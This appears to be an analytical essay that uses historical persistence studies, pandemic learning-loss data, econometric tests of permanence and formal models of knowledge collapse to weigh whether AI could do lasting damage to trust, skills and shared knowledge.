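Sevilla later judged the slave trade study more favourably, after agreeing with a commenter that it was unfair to exclude people from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria as unusual cases because they made up about a quarter of the sample. Conley and Kelly's stricter test came three years later, so "moderate" now seems slightly generous for the slave trade but reasonable for the idea that some beliefs last for generations.

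The political scientists Alexandra Cirone and Tom Pepinsky searched leading journals from 2000 to 2021 for studies of causes whose effects lasted at least ten years, as Broadstreet's *The Persistence of Historical Persistence* describes. Half of the claims concerned effects over decades and 47% effects over centuries. Germany and the rest of Europe received the most attention. Cirone and Pepinsky agree that resemblance between neighbours can distort results, but point out that many papers correct for it.

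They also describe a dilemma that better statistics cannot fully remove. A researcher who wants to know whether the Inquisition made towns poorer must decide whether to compare only towns with similar schooling today. If the Inquisition made towns poorer by discouraging schooling, this comparison hides part of its effect. But schooling affects income, so a researcher who ignores it may blame the Inquisition for income gaps that come from differences in schooling with other causes.

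None of these reviews can show how often beliefs recover. Sevilla reviewed seven papers that the philosopher William MacAskill was thinking of citing in a book, and Cirone and Pepinsky counted only effects that had lasted. If 100 societies suffered a shock to trust and 90 recovered within a generation, researchers would have little reason to study the 90, so a reader of the journals would see ten cases of lasting damage and almost no recoveries.

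Beliefs can change fast. Voigtländer and Voth mention that attitudes to homosexuality, working women and sex before marriage have changed radically since the 1960s. Their study is more informative than most about recovery, because it includes some towns where medieval antisemitism disappeared and others where it survived.

### Learning after the school closures

The school closures of 2020 and 2021 are a better match for AI in two respects. They affected most countries at about the same time, and nobody intended them to harm learning. In 2023, Bastian Betthäuser, Anders Bach-Mortensen and Per Engzell combined 42 studies from 15 countries and found that pupils had lost about 35% of a normal school year's learning. The loss appeared early in the pandemic and had changed little by mid-2022.

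In the United States, the National Assessment of Educational Progress tests large samples of pupils in the fourth grade (about age ten) and the eighth grade (about age fourteen). These are the changes in average scores since 2019, on a 500-point scale:

| Test | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, fourth grade | −5 | −3 |
| Maths, eighth grade | −8 | −8 |
| Reading, fourth grade | −3 | −5 |
| Reading, eighth grade | −3 | −5 |

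Only younger pupils' maths had improved, and reading had worsened after schools reopened. England did better. The share of eleven-year-olds who reached the expected standard in reading was 73% in 2019 and 75% in 2025. In maths it fell from 79% in 2019 to 71% in 2022 and had recovered only to 74% by 2025.

School closures are unlikely to explain all of the American decline. Eighth-graders' reading scores had already fallen between 2017 and 2019, and they fell again after 2022, which lost lessons alone cannot easily explain. Pupils were also still missing school more often than before the pandemic, so part of the cause remained.

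Average scores can also hide lasting harm, as total employment can after a slump. American fourth-graders in the early 2030s will have been born after school closures began, so average fourth-grade scores may return to normal even if the pupils who missed lessons in 2020 never catch up.

A short interruption can grow into a larger loss. After an earthquake in northern Pakistan in 2005, schools near the fault closed for about 14 weeks. Four years later, according to research by Tahir Andrabi, Benjamin Daniels and Jishnu Das, children there were at least one and a half school years behind similar children further away. They had kept falling behind after going back to school, perhaps because teachers moved on to new material before pupils had learned the old. Children whose mothers had some education did not fall behind, so the right help seems to have kept the loss from growing.

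### What carries over to AI

The historical cases suggest one way AI could do lasting damage to trust. If people often meet convincing fakes, it is sensible for them to doubt what they see and hear, just as it was sensible to doubt neighbours in a town full of informers. As with the informers, some of the suspicion could remain even after better tools made fakes easy to detect. Whether AI is already changing people's skills and opinions is a separate question that needs evidence from people who use it.

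The size of the historical effects cannot be applied directly to AI. The slave trade and the Inquisition threatened people with enslavement, prison or death for centuries, and the Stasi spied on East Germans for about four decades. People have used chatbots widely only since late 2022, mostly by choice, and they can stop. A weaker and shorter shock would normally have a smaller effect. Even the long shocks had fairly small average effects on trust, so an analyst who expects AI to destroy trust for generations needs evidence beyond these studies.

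AI's reach is a reason for more concern. Anti-Semitism faded faster in German cities that took in many newcomers, and East Germans could copy institutions that worked in the West. If AI weakened trust or skills in most countries at the same time, there would be fewer unaffected people and institutions to learn from. The school closures also affected most countries, but teachers still knew how to teach when schools reopened.

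Wide reach also makes the damage harder to measure. Persistence studies depend on comparing places that a shock hit hard with places it hardly touched. Researchers can still compare countries, schools or professions that adopted AI early with ones that adopted it late. But if AI lowers trust equally everywhere, for example because everyone sees the same fakes, these comparisons will show no effect.

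## Can data show whether a change is permanent?

When researchers have no unaffected places to compare, they have to use a single record, such as forty years of surveys, to judge whether a loss of trust is fading. This is hard because a loss that fades slowly can look almost the same for decades as one that never fades. Economists faced this problem in the 1980s when they asked whether recessions do permanent damage, and their work shows how much data an answer requires.

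### A slow return looks like no return

The simplest model of recovery is the first-order autoregression. It tracks the gap between a quantity and its long-run trend:

gap this year = φ × gap last year + new shock

Here φ is the share of the gap that survives from one year to the next. If φ is 0.5, half the remaining gap closes each year. If φ is 1, every shock lasts forever, which economists call a unit root. A half-life of ten years means a φ of about 0.933.

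A unit-root test assumes that φ is 1 and checks whether the data make this implausible. The researcher estimates φ and divides its distance from 1 by the standard error, which measures how far such estimates typically stray from the truth. With T years of data, the standard error is roughly √((1 − φ²)/T). For a half-life of ten years and 30 yearly observations, that is 0.066. The true φ is 0.067 below 1, which is about one standard error. Errors of that size are common, so the researcher could not rule out permanence even though half of every shock disappears within ten years.

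Researchers usually want the estimate of φ to be at least two standard errors below 1, which in this example takes about 115 years of data. Unit-root tests require a larger distance. The researcher calculates the average from the same data, so even a series with no tendency to return will cross its own average, and estimates of φ tend to come out below 1 even when the true value is 1. MacKinnon (1990), in *Critical Values for Cointegration Tests*, used simulations to show that allowing for this requires a distance of about 2.86 standard errors if the researcher has to estimate the average, and 3.41 if there is also a trend to estimate. Those distances would take about 240 and 340 years of data. Even then, the test would succeed only about half the time, because chance would often leave the estimate short of the threshold.

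Campbell and Perron (1991), in *Pitfalls and Opportunities*, simulated 5,000 series of 100 observations for each of several values of φ and ran a standard test on every series. The half-lives below treat each observation as a year.

| φ | Half-life | Samples in which the test ruled out permanence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 year | 96% |
| 0.80 | 3 years | 70% |
| 0.90 | 7 years | 29% |
| 0.95 | 14 years | 14% |
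| 0.98 | 34 years | 10% |
| 1 | none | 9% (all wrongly) |

With a century of data, the test is good at recognising shocks that fade within a year or two, but it can hardly distinguish a shock with a half-life of 34 years from a permanent one.

Campbell and Perron explain that the power of tests for permanent change depends on the number of years the data cover, so measuring more often barely helps. Chatbot logs may be extremely detailed, but they cover only about four years of widespread use.

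The tests can also make the opposite mistake, treating a partly permanent change as temporary. In another of the simulations, four-fifths of each shock vanished after one period and one-fifth lasted forever. The test wrongly ruled out a unit root in 71% of samples. If a harm followed this pattern and cost D in its first year, its total cost at a 2% discount rate would be about 11D, with more than nine-tenths of that coming from the permanent part.

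Campbell and Perron still defend the tests as an aid to forecasting. In their simulations with a 14-year half-life, forecasts 20 years ahead were more accurate when shocks were treated as permanent than when the speed of return was estimated. So a planner who looks only 20 years ahead may lose little by mistaking a slowly fading shock for a permanent one. The mistake matters more for ranking threats, because at a 2% discount rate a loss with a 14-year half-life has a present value of about 14D, while a permanent one has a present value of 50D.

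### Breaks in the trend

In *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series*, Nelson and Plosser (1982) tested 14 long American series. They could not reject a unit root in output or in many of the others, and several economists concluded that most shocks to the economy have permanent effects.

Perron (1989) offered another explanation in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*. Suppose an economy recovers from every ordinary recession within two years, but one exceptional crash permanently lowers its output by 20%. If a researcher fits a single straight trend to the whole record, output will seem to stay above the trend for decades and then below it for decades. The test will then suggest that shocks do not fade, even though all but one did. Perron proved that a longer record does not fix this error.

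When Perron allowed for one break in the trend, he could reject a unit root in 11 of the 14 series. The break came with the crash of 1929, which lowered the level of the series. In quarterly American output since the Second World War, the break came with the oil price shock of 1973, after which growth slowed. He interpreted these as the only two shocks with lasting effects, the first on the level of output and the second on its growth.

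Zivot and Andrews, in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, object that Perron treated the dates of the breaks as known in advance. He chose 1929 and 1973 because he knew what had happened then, and anyone who searches for a date can find an apparent break in a series that only drifts at random. An analyst who sees a fall in trust and dates the break to the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 faces the same objection. A change in how people report AI accidents could also look like a break in the counts.

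Perron's account has support from other countries. Cheung found in *Aggregate output dynamics in the twentieth century* that annual output in the G7 countries fits passing deviations from a shifting trend better than permanent shocks. But a shift in the trend is itself a lasting change, and if the trend may shift every year, the model is the same as one with a unit root.

Some economists think data cannot show whether a change is permanent. In *Unit Roots in Real GNP* (1989), Christiano and Eichenbaum ask whether economists know if American output has a unit root, and whether they should care. Their abstract reads, in full, "No, and maybe not." Series with and without a unit root differ only in how a shock today should change a forecast for the infinitely distant future, which no finite record contains. When they fitted two very similar models to postwar American output, one implied that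 shocks were permanent and the other that they faded. They thought the data could not settle how large a shock's effect would be even five years later.

The choice between a permanent and a fading model seems to matter for risk assessment, even where the data can't show which is right. Rudebusch (1992), in *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series*, re-examined Nelson and Plosser's data and found that the two models gave very different descriptions of many of the series.

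Perron's view that many shocks pass and a few last is plausible for the United States. It fits less well with Cerra and Saxena's finding of lasting losses after every type of recession, perhaps because the American economy rebounds more strongly than most.

### Does heat lower output once or slow its growth?

Climate economists agree that unusually hot years tend to reduce output in hot countries, but they have a similar dispute about whether a permanently hotter climate would lower the level of output or its rate of growth. Their estimates of damage change by a factor of ten depending on the answer.

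Suppose an economy of 100 normally grows by 2% a year, and one hot year cuts that to 1%, leaving output at 101 instead of 102. If heat affects only the level of output, the economy grows by about 3% in the next normal year and returns to its old path, at 104. If heat affects growth, the economy grows by only the usual 2% and reaches 103. The two cases are identical in the first year, and ordinary ups and downs can easily hide the one-percentage-point difference in the second year. But after fifty hot years in a row, output would be 1% below its old path if heat affects only the level, and about 39% below it if heat affects growth.

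Nath, Ramey and Klenow (2025), in *How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?*, compare projections for 2099 under both assumptions with their own, which assumes 3.7°C of warming:

| Assumed effect of warming | Loss of world output | Loss in Sub-Saharan Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Level only | 2–3% | 5% |
| Long-lasting but temporary effect on growth | 8–13% | 21% |
| Permanent effect on growth | 20–30% | 88% |

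Their middle answer comes from a model in which each country builds partly on its own technology and partly on that of the leading countries. If a tenth of its technology comes from the leaders each year, a tenth of any gap closes each year. This is a first-order autoregression with a φ of 0.9, so a passing shock has a half-life of about seven years. If heat instead reduces the country's technology by 1% every year, the gap widens to about 10%, where the yearly catch-up offsets the yearly loss, so growth is slower for decades but not forever. A country would fall behind without limit only if it used no technology from abroad.

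Several facts suggest that countries learn from each other. Technologically leading countries grow at similar rates, regardless of how many patents each one produces. Differences in income between countries last a long time, but differences in growth rates tend to be temporary.

Nath and colleagues then looked at data from 1960 to 2019. In a country with an average temperature of 25°C, an unexpected rise of 1°C reduced output by about 1% that year, and the loss was slightly larger five years later. But about 40% of the extra warmth remained after one year and 20% after five, so some of the apparent persistence came from the remaining warmth. To allow for this, they divided the total response of output over ten years by the total response of temperature.

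*The Economic Impact of Low- and High-Frequency Temperature Changes* (2025) separates slow changes in temperature from fast ones. It shows that a standard estimate is a weighted average of their two effects, with weights that depend on how much each kind of change contributes to the variation in the data. Suppose a degree of slow warming reduces output by 3%, a degree of fast variation reduces it by 1%, and fast variation makes up 90% of the total. The standard estimate will be 1.2%, well below the effect of slow warming, which is what people want to know. An analyst could make the same mistake by using week-long trials of AI to predict the effects of using it for a career.

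The middle answer is more convincing than either extreme, but much of the support for it comes from the theory of shared technology. Other researchers still disagree. Nath and colleagues cite a study that tested many models on data they had not been fitted to, and its preferred model implied losses of only 1–3%. They also call their own projections for the hottest countries tenuous, because those countries will reach temperatures that no country in the data has experienced.

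Catching up with the leading countries also helps only if those countries are unharmed. Nath and colleagues allow for a permanent slowdown in the leading countries' innovation, which adds almost one percentage point to the world's loss, but they have no direct evidence of how large the slowdown would be.

### Does recovery weaken before a collapse?

Researchers can measure how quickly a system recovers from small shocks instead of waiting to see whether it recovers from a large one. Many systems recover more slowly as they approach a tipping point, an effect called critical slowing down.

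The shallow lake with a loss rate of 0.52 turns green when the phosphorus load passes about 0.074. At a load of 0.05, a small disturbance to the clear lake has a half-life of about 2.5 units of the model's time. At 0.07 the half-life is about 7, and at 0.073 it is about 20. In yearly data, φ would rise towards 1 as the load rose. The lake would resemble its recent past more closely (higher autocorrelation), and its fluctuations would grow because old disturbances had not faded when new ones arrived (higher variance). Researchers use increases in both autocorrelation and variance as early warning signals.

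The signals have worked in cases where researchers already had good reason to expect a tipping point of the kind that produces them. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes laboratory experiments in which yeast and cyanobacteria recovered more slowly as they neared collapse. In a field experiment, researchers added predatory fish to one lake, kept a neighbouring lake as a control, and saw warning signals before the first lake's food web changed.

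Boettiger and colleagues also list ways in which the signals fail:

- A large outside shock can push a system into a new regime without any slowing beforehand.
- In some models of animal populations, variance falls before a collapse.
- Recovery can slow down during a smooth change that leads to no tipping point.
- The signal may appear in only one part of a system. In one model of a fish-like population with young, adults and predators, it appeared only among the young, and only for some kinds of disturbance.

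In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) tested whether the signals would be useful to a beekeeper. They showed that standard models of a honey bee colony do slow down before collapse, but in their simulations the signal became statistically clear only after about 1,600 days of data. With one year of data, which is more realistic for a hive, no lasting signal appeared.

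They then examined ten real hives in northern Italy. Parasitic mites destroyed five of the colonies, while treatment kept the other five almost free of mites. Every 20 minutes, sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive. For each possible signal, the researchers calculated how often a doomed hive would score higher than a surviving one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Variance scored 0.32 with daily averages and 0.53 with the full data, and autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38. A fall in average temperature scored highest, at 0.57 and 0.66.

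With five hives on each side, a single hive can move a score by up to 0.2, so the ranking of the signals is uncertain. The study still shows that a signal predicted by theory can be useless in practice. Warning signals would be harder to detect in public trust than in a beehive, because researchers survey trust far less often and have no agreed model of how it might collapse. Steady readings or rising variance would therefore be only weak evidence about whether trust is close to collapse.

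Comparing many units at one moment may need less data than following one unit for years. If schools began to differ increasingly in how well pupils could check a claim, that might be a warning, but schools differ anyway. *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (Bandara, Yu and Masuda, 2026) corrects for such differences by subtracting each unit's earlier level, recorded far from the tipping point, before measuring the spread. In some of its simulations, the uncorrected spread shrank as the tipping point approached, while the corrected spread grew. The corrected measure still worked well with up to 80% of the units missing. So far the evidence comes only from simulations, and the method requires a record of the earlier levels.

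### Better evidence about AI

Researchers can test whether an effect of AI outlasts its use by taking the AI away. In a withdrawal experiment with junior lawyers, for example, they could randomly assign one group to use an AI tool throughout, a second to use it for six months and then stop, and a third never to use it. All three groups would take the same tests without AI. The difference between the second and third groups would be the harm that remains after lawyers stop using the tool. The Polish study of endoscopists had no comparison group without AI.

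One follow-up test is not enough to show whether a change is permanent. Suppose the lawyers who stopped using AI score 8 points below those who never used it, and 4 points below three months later. The gap may be halving every three months, or it may have settled at 4. A third test at six months can distinguish these, because the gap should be 2 points if it is halving and 4 if it has settled.

The study also has to be large enough. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each group has 200 people, the standard error of the gap is 2 points. The two possibilities are then only one standard error apart, as in the example with 30 years of data. With 800 people in each group, they are two standard errors apart. Researchers can enlarge the sample by recruiting more lawyers, which is not an option when each data point is a year.

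Experiments of this kind usually last months, so they can reveal a half-life of a few months more easily than one of twenty years. They also cannot remove AI from a whole society, so a volunteer who stops using it will still read news that other people wrote with it.

Analysts can study longer periods and larger groups by using staggered adoption. Hospitals, schools and firms take up AI at different times, and those still without it show what would have happened otherwise. If hospitals with three years of use have the same loss of skill as those with one, AI has probably had a level effect. If the loss is larger after three years, it may be compounding. Analysts should compare new adopters with hospitals that have not adopted AI, not with earlier adopters, where skill may still be changing. They should also check whether skill at the early adopters was already changing differently before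 they took up AI.

Data on AI adoption alone cannot show whether the harm would fade if people stopped using AI. Researchers also need data from places that stop, perhaps because a contract ends or a school bans it. Places rarely stop at random, since a hospital may drop a tool because its doctors were losing their skills. A district-wide ban is therefore a better test than individual schools' decisions.

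All these designs work better with a baseline measured before people began using AI, but such baselines are hard to get. Chatbots spread so quickly after late 2022 that few organisations had measured the relevant skills beforehand. American reading tests do have earlier scores, but the school closures came between those scores and the arrival of chatbots. Students who have used AI since they first learned to write have no earlier unaided performance to compare with. Comparison groups are also becoming harder to find, because people who have never used AI are increasingly rare and less typical.

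The tools also keep changing. A hospital that has used AI for three years began with an older system than a hospital that started this year, so a difference between them may come from the system rather than the length of use. By the end of a five-year study, the tool may no longer exist, and its successor may do a different part of the job. A half-life measured with a chatbot that drafts paragraphs may not apply to an agent that completes whole projects.

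Researchers can reduce these problems by keeping one version of a tool available throughout a study and recording which version each person used. They can also give the same supervised test, without AI, to a new random sample every year. A baseline from 2026 comes too late to show the effects of the first chatbots, but it would help researchers measure the effects of tools people start using in 2027.

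## Could AI tip shared knowledge into lasting decline?

People have used chatbots widely for only about four years, which is too short for data to show whether a society's shared knowledge is heading for lasting decline. Several economists and computer scientists have instead built formal models of how such a decline could happen. Most of these models have two stable states, like the lake that can be either clear or green, and each model's tipping point comes from an assumption that other researchers can question or test.

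### When advice replaces learning

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) built the best-known of these models in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In it, a good decision needs both general and personal knowledge. General knowledge is shared, such as how a disease works or what a bond is. Personal knowledge concerns one case, such as a patient's symptoms or an investor's plans. The two are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more useful. In the model, knowing the details of a case is worth nothing without general knowledge.

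When people make an effort to learn about their own case, they also add to shared knowledge as a by-product. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes their own system (the private signal) and may also post the solution where others can find it (the public signal). The post does almost nothing for the programmer, so nobody tracks down a bug just to post the solution. If an AI agent gives good advice about the individual case, people have less reason to work the problem out themselves, so they add less to what everyone knows.

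General knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases and financial products appear. Acemoglu and colleagues measure the stock of general knowledge, X, by how precisely people understand the current state of the world. From one generation of decision-makers to the next, it changes like this:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + L) + S

L is what people's efforts add to the stock of shared knowledge, X, and S is how much the world changes. If X is 4 and S is 0.05, L has to be 1 to keep X at 4. If L is only 0.5, X falls to about 3.7.

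Whether the decline feeds on itself depends on how strongly people respond to the reward for learning, which economists express as an elasticity. With an elasticity of 4, a 10% smaller reward reduces effort by about 34%. The model has a stable state without general knowledge only if the elasticity is above 4.

To see why, suppose that a small stock of knowledge halves. Maintaining it now takes only about a quarter as much new learning, because there is less to go out of date. The reward for learning falls by about 29%, because people less often know enough to use the details of their case. With an elasticity of 2, they put in half as much effort, which is more than the quarter they need, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they put in only an eighth as much, and the stock keeps falling towards zero.

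When the elasticity is above 4 and AI is not too accurate, a society's stock of general knowledge either settles at a high level or falls to zero, depending on whether it starts above or below a threshold. More accurate AI lowers the high level and raises the threshold until the two meet. Beyond that accuracy, general knowledge falls to zero from any starting level.

When the elasticity is below 4, better AI still lowers the stock of general knowledge, but the stock would recover from any level above zero if people stopped using AI. The harm would be transient, though recovery could take several generations of decision-makers. An elasticity above 4 can produce hysteresis, where the decline persists even after people stop using AI.

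### Why better advice can make people worse off

Suppose people without AI get the general part of a decision right 90% of the time and the details of the case right 60% of the time. They need both, so they succeed 54% of the time. With fairly accurate AI, they might get the general part right 85% of the time and the details 80% of the time, which raises their success rate to 68%. With very accurate AI, those figures might be 50% and 98%, which lowers their success rate to 49%.

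These numbers are invented, but welfare in the model also rises with AI's accuracy at first and then falls. Each improvement in the advice adds less than the one before, while each loss of general knowledge does more harm as that knowledge becomes scarcer.

Acemoglu and colleagues therefore propose adding random errors to AI advice to cap its accuracy at the level where welfare peaks. If general knowledge is already too low, regulators would first suspend AI advice until it recovered. The suspension works only if general knowledge is still above the threshold that applies without AI, so regulators could act too late. The calculation also includes only long-run average welfare, so it ignores any losses during the suspension, however long it lasts. At a 2% discount rate, by contrast, the first 35 years account for half the value of a permanent benefit.

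Regulators would also need to set the cap precisely. With an elasticity above 4, the best accuracy for a very large community is more than 80% of the accuracy that causes complete collapse. The lake posed the same problem, since the best level of pollution was just below the level that turned it green.

Their other remedy is to pool knowledge better, such as through public forums, professional networks and open archives. In the model this always helps, because each person's effort reaches more people and gives them more reason to learn. But in a very large community, withstanding AI that is twice as accurate requires roughly squaring the capacity for sharing knowledge, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

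Mandatory training could also help prevent a collapse. According to the Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, AI would erode but not eliminate shared knowledge in professions that require training.

### Objections to the collapse model

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model contains only identical people who choose once how much effort to make and then leave, with no overlap between generations. Real communities include older experts who teach, write and correct others. AI advice gives them little reason to stop, because they aren't learning just to make their own next decision. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who pass on what they know to younger relatives. If even a few such people keep adding to general knowledge, it cannot fall to zero.

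The mathematics supports Robbins on this point. Acemoglu and colleagues find that a steady inflow of new knowledge from AI eliminates the state without knowledge. An inflow from experienced teachers would have the same effect, though the stock of knowledge could still settle at a low level. But if AI discourages people from becoming experts, the teachers will run out after a working lifetime. Robbins's objection is therefore stronger against complete collapse than against a long decline.

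Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that people may learn too little when others receive much of the benefit, but they doubt that this must end in collapse. Their most important objection is that nobody has measured how strongly people's effort to learn responds to AI. AI may have little effect on the effort of doctors and engineers, because licences, liability and professional reputation keep them learning. People without such pressures may respond much more, so some fields could collapse while others remain healthy.

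History also gives a reason to doubt that the elasticity is above 4 everywhere. Human knowledge grew from very little, but in the model, an elasticity above 4 would have made such a small stock shrink to nothing. So either people respond less strongly than that, or curiosity and teaching add knowledge in ways the model leaves out.

Kallel and El Louadi suggest estimating the elasticity from workplaces that adopt AI at different times. But they define it as how strongly effort responds to AI's accuracy, while the threshold of 4 applies to how strongly effort responds to its reward. Researchers therefore could not compare the estimate directly with the threshold.

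Another objection is that AI itself produces general knowledge. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, has given biologists results they can all use, and other systems produce new mathematics. AI can also help programmers turn private fixes into public documentation. Acemoglu and colleagues include such contributions in extensions of their model. They find that more accurate AI advice still reduces general knowledge if AI's own contribution stays fixed, and that very accurate advice still exhausts it if AI improves the pooling of knowledge only moderately.

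But shared knowledge could rise if AI's contribution grows quickly with its accuracy. This seems likely in mathematics and parts of biology. It is less certain in fields where checking an answer is slow or expensive.

Kallel and El Louadi also object that the model cannot represent new kinds of skill that people develop by working with AI. They point out that people have feared mental decline before, as when Socrates warned that writing would weaken memory, although earlier tools did not do people's reasoning for them. Finally, they object that no company wants to make its product less accurate, so a general cap of the kind proposed would require an international agreement that states could hardly verify. Individual professions could still limit the AI advice they accept.

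They also list findings that would count against the model:

- People contribute as much public knowledge as before in fields where AI use is high, once researchers allow for discussions that have merely moved elsewhere.
- People spend the time AI saves them on other work that adds to public knowledge.
- AI adds at least as much general knowledge as it displaces.
- AI advice does not get worse in fields where people have stopped contributing.

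The last one tests only Kallel and El Louadi's own simplified version of the equations. In the original equations, the advice stays just as accurate, but people lose the general knowledge they need to use it.

### When people and chatbots repeat each other

A society could keep trying to learn and still settle on false beliefs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a chatbot learns opinions from its users and repeats them back. The users treat the chatbot as an independent source, so they count their own opinions twice and become more confident in them. The chatbot then learns from these firmer opinions.

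In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one chatbot estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person makes imperfect measurements and also listens to the chatbot. The chatbot gives each person's belief a weight of λ1, and each person gives the chatbot's belief a weight of λ2, where 1 means as much as their own. The group locks in a false belief if

(N − 1)λ1λ2 > 1

With four people and a chatbot, N is 5. If λ1 is 0.4 and λ2 is 0.5, the product (N − 1)λ1λ2 is 0.8. Evidence that the four people share with the chatbot comes back to them at 0.8 of its original weight, then at 0.64, and so on. They become overconfident, but the returning evidence keeps losing weight, and new measurements eventually correct any early mistakes.

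If λ1 rises to 0.6, the product is 1.2 and each echo is stronger than the last. A measurement then ends up with about six times the weight of one made ten round trips later, so the first few measurements, including their errors, determine what everyone believes.

With 100 people, both weights need to be only slightly above 0.1. If the weights stayed the same as the group grew, lock-in would look almost unavoidable for a chatbot with a billion users. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. If the chatbot gave each of 100 people a weight of 1/100, as a simple poll does, the product would equal λ2, and lock-in would happen only if people trusted the chatbot more than themselves.

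The tipping point depends on both double counting and enough trust. It would disappear if trust were lower, or if people and chatbots recognised their own opinions coming back to them. Fact-checking, or AI that learns from sources other than its users, would also work against it. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar loop and found that AI trained on data from one topic or community reliably improved learning, but that replacing such specialised systems with a single global one made learning worse in at least one respect.

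The word "lock-in" is also slightly too strong for these equations, because the false belief needs the loop to sustain it. If trust fell enough to reduce the product from 1.2 to 0.8, each round trip would remove a fifth of the confidence people had inherited from earlier echoes. Their own measurements would eventually outweigh what remained, though the false belief might fade slowly.

### A test on real chats

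Qiu and colleagues first tested the loop by having GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, simulate 100 people and an authority that learned from them. On all four contested topics, opinions moved close to one extreme. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, so the result is weak evidence about real users.

They then examined WildChat, a collection of about 840,000 conversations between 167,000 users and versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. If the loop exists, variety should start falling faster when a version trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

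On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three updates the researchers could test. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users. All six of their measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The sample is large but contains only three updates, so anything else that changed around those dates could explain the result. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why variety dropped. Less variety is also weak evidence of lock-in, since users can discuss fewer ideas without believing anything false.

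### Model collapse

An earlier worry was that the AI models themselves would decline. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on their own output get worse and lose rare material, an effect known as model collapse.

Suppose one word in 100 in some human writing is "heron", and each new model learns only from 100 words written by the previous one. The first model's text has a 37% chance of leaving the word out, and if it does, no later model can learn it. If developers keep the original writing in the training data, the word can't disappear in this way.

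Developers now often train models on a mix of human and AI-written text. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research in which adding AI-written text made training more efficient, but training only on AI-written text could make models worse. Models can also learn safely from their own output when a computer can check it, as with games and formal proofs. Leading models have kept improving while AI-written text has spread online, so model collapse now looks like a manageable engineering problem.

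Old data can't protect human knowledge as well as it protects AI models. Kallel and El Louadi point out that model collapse is a statistical effect, while the decline of human knowledge depends on incentives and institutions. An archive from 2022 would preserve the word "heron" but contain nothing about a disease that first appeared in 2030.

### A temporary rise in AI use

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models people's ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. They maintain this capacity by exploring, which includes diagnosing problems, trying alternatives and correcting mistakes. AI that supplies an answer immediately leaves them less exploring to do. Capacity, z, changes at the rate

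dz/dt = ηs·z^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

Here s is the amount of exploration, η is how quickly exploration builds capacity, and ρ is how quickly capacity fades without it.

The tipping point comes from assuming that γ is greater than 1. A weak capacity then rebuilds especially slowly, because fewer mentors and established routines remain to help. If γ is below 1, capacity recovers smoothly once people use less AI. Assuming γ is above 1 seems reasonable for a craft that people learn from one another, but less so for a skill that someone can relearn alone from a manual.

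Battu illustrates the model with γ = 2, η = 4 and ρ = 1. Exploration is 0.85 without AI and 0.25 with full AI use. The table applies these values to people who start at a capacity of 0.95, use AI fully for some years and then cut back. It assumes capacity halves every four years if nobody explores.

| AI use afterwards, as a share of full use | Capacity recovers to | Recovery fails if capacity has fallen below | Years of full use before recovery fails |
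|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.05 | 29 |
| 25% | 0.88 | 0.12 | 21 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.29 | 13 |
| More than 58% | no recovery | any level | none needed |

On these figures, a temporary rise in AI use can leave a permanent loss, but only after a long period of full use. Ten years of full use would reduce capacity to about 0.38, and capacity would still recover if people then cut their use by at least half. The larger danger is that they cut back too little. The real numbers could be very different, because Battu did not fit the model to data.

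Once capacity is below the threshold, removing the AI is not enough to restore it. Battu suggests apprenticeships, protected practice and retraining to raise it back above that level. Better design could prevent the problem. Software that asks users for their own diagnosis first, or offers competing explanations, might lead them to explore more, in which case AI would increase capacity.

Battu also proposes an experiment in which teams reach the same final level of AI use by different routes. If their past use doesn't affect how they handle new problems, the model is unnecessary.

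People may let the decline happen because the benefits come first and part of the harm falls on others. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each person gains by leaving work to AI, but standards of knowledge fall for everyone. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) places the conflict inside a firm, where a manager focused on the short term sees the wage savings but not the firm's later loss of adaptability.

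### A threshold without data behind it

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, give the most specific threshold. In their model, people hand more tasks to AI when it is better than they are, then lose skill through disuse, which gives them more reason to hand over tasks. The model rates the capability of both AI and people from 0 to 1. In simulations, average human capability stays above 0.80 until AI reaches about 0.80. It is 0.59 when AI reaches 0.85, and 0.16 when AI reaches 0.90.

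Park and colleagues rate real AI systems by comparing their test scores with those of human experts. By this measure, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in 2025, although the tests may overstate how well AI does real work. If the threshold is right, AI passed it years ago, and human skills should already be declining wherever people rely on AI for most of their work.

The evidence for the threshold is much weaker than its precision suggests. Park and colleagues used four cases, including the Polish endoscopists, to estimate how fast people forget, but they used only one measurement of decline from each, which almost any model of decay can match.

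They also fitted their learning equation to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, using internet adoption to represent how much people delegate. The equation accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores, but this can't show that the threshold exists. The threshold depends on lost skill leading to more delegation, and they left out that feedback and took internet adoption as given.

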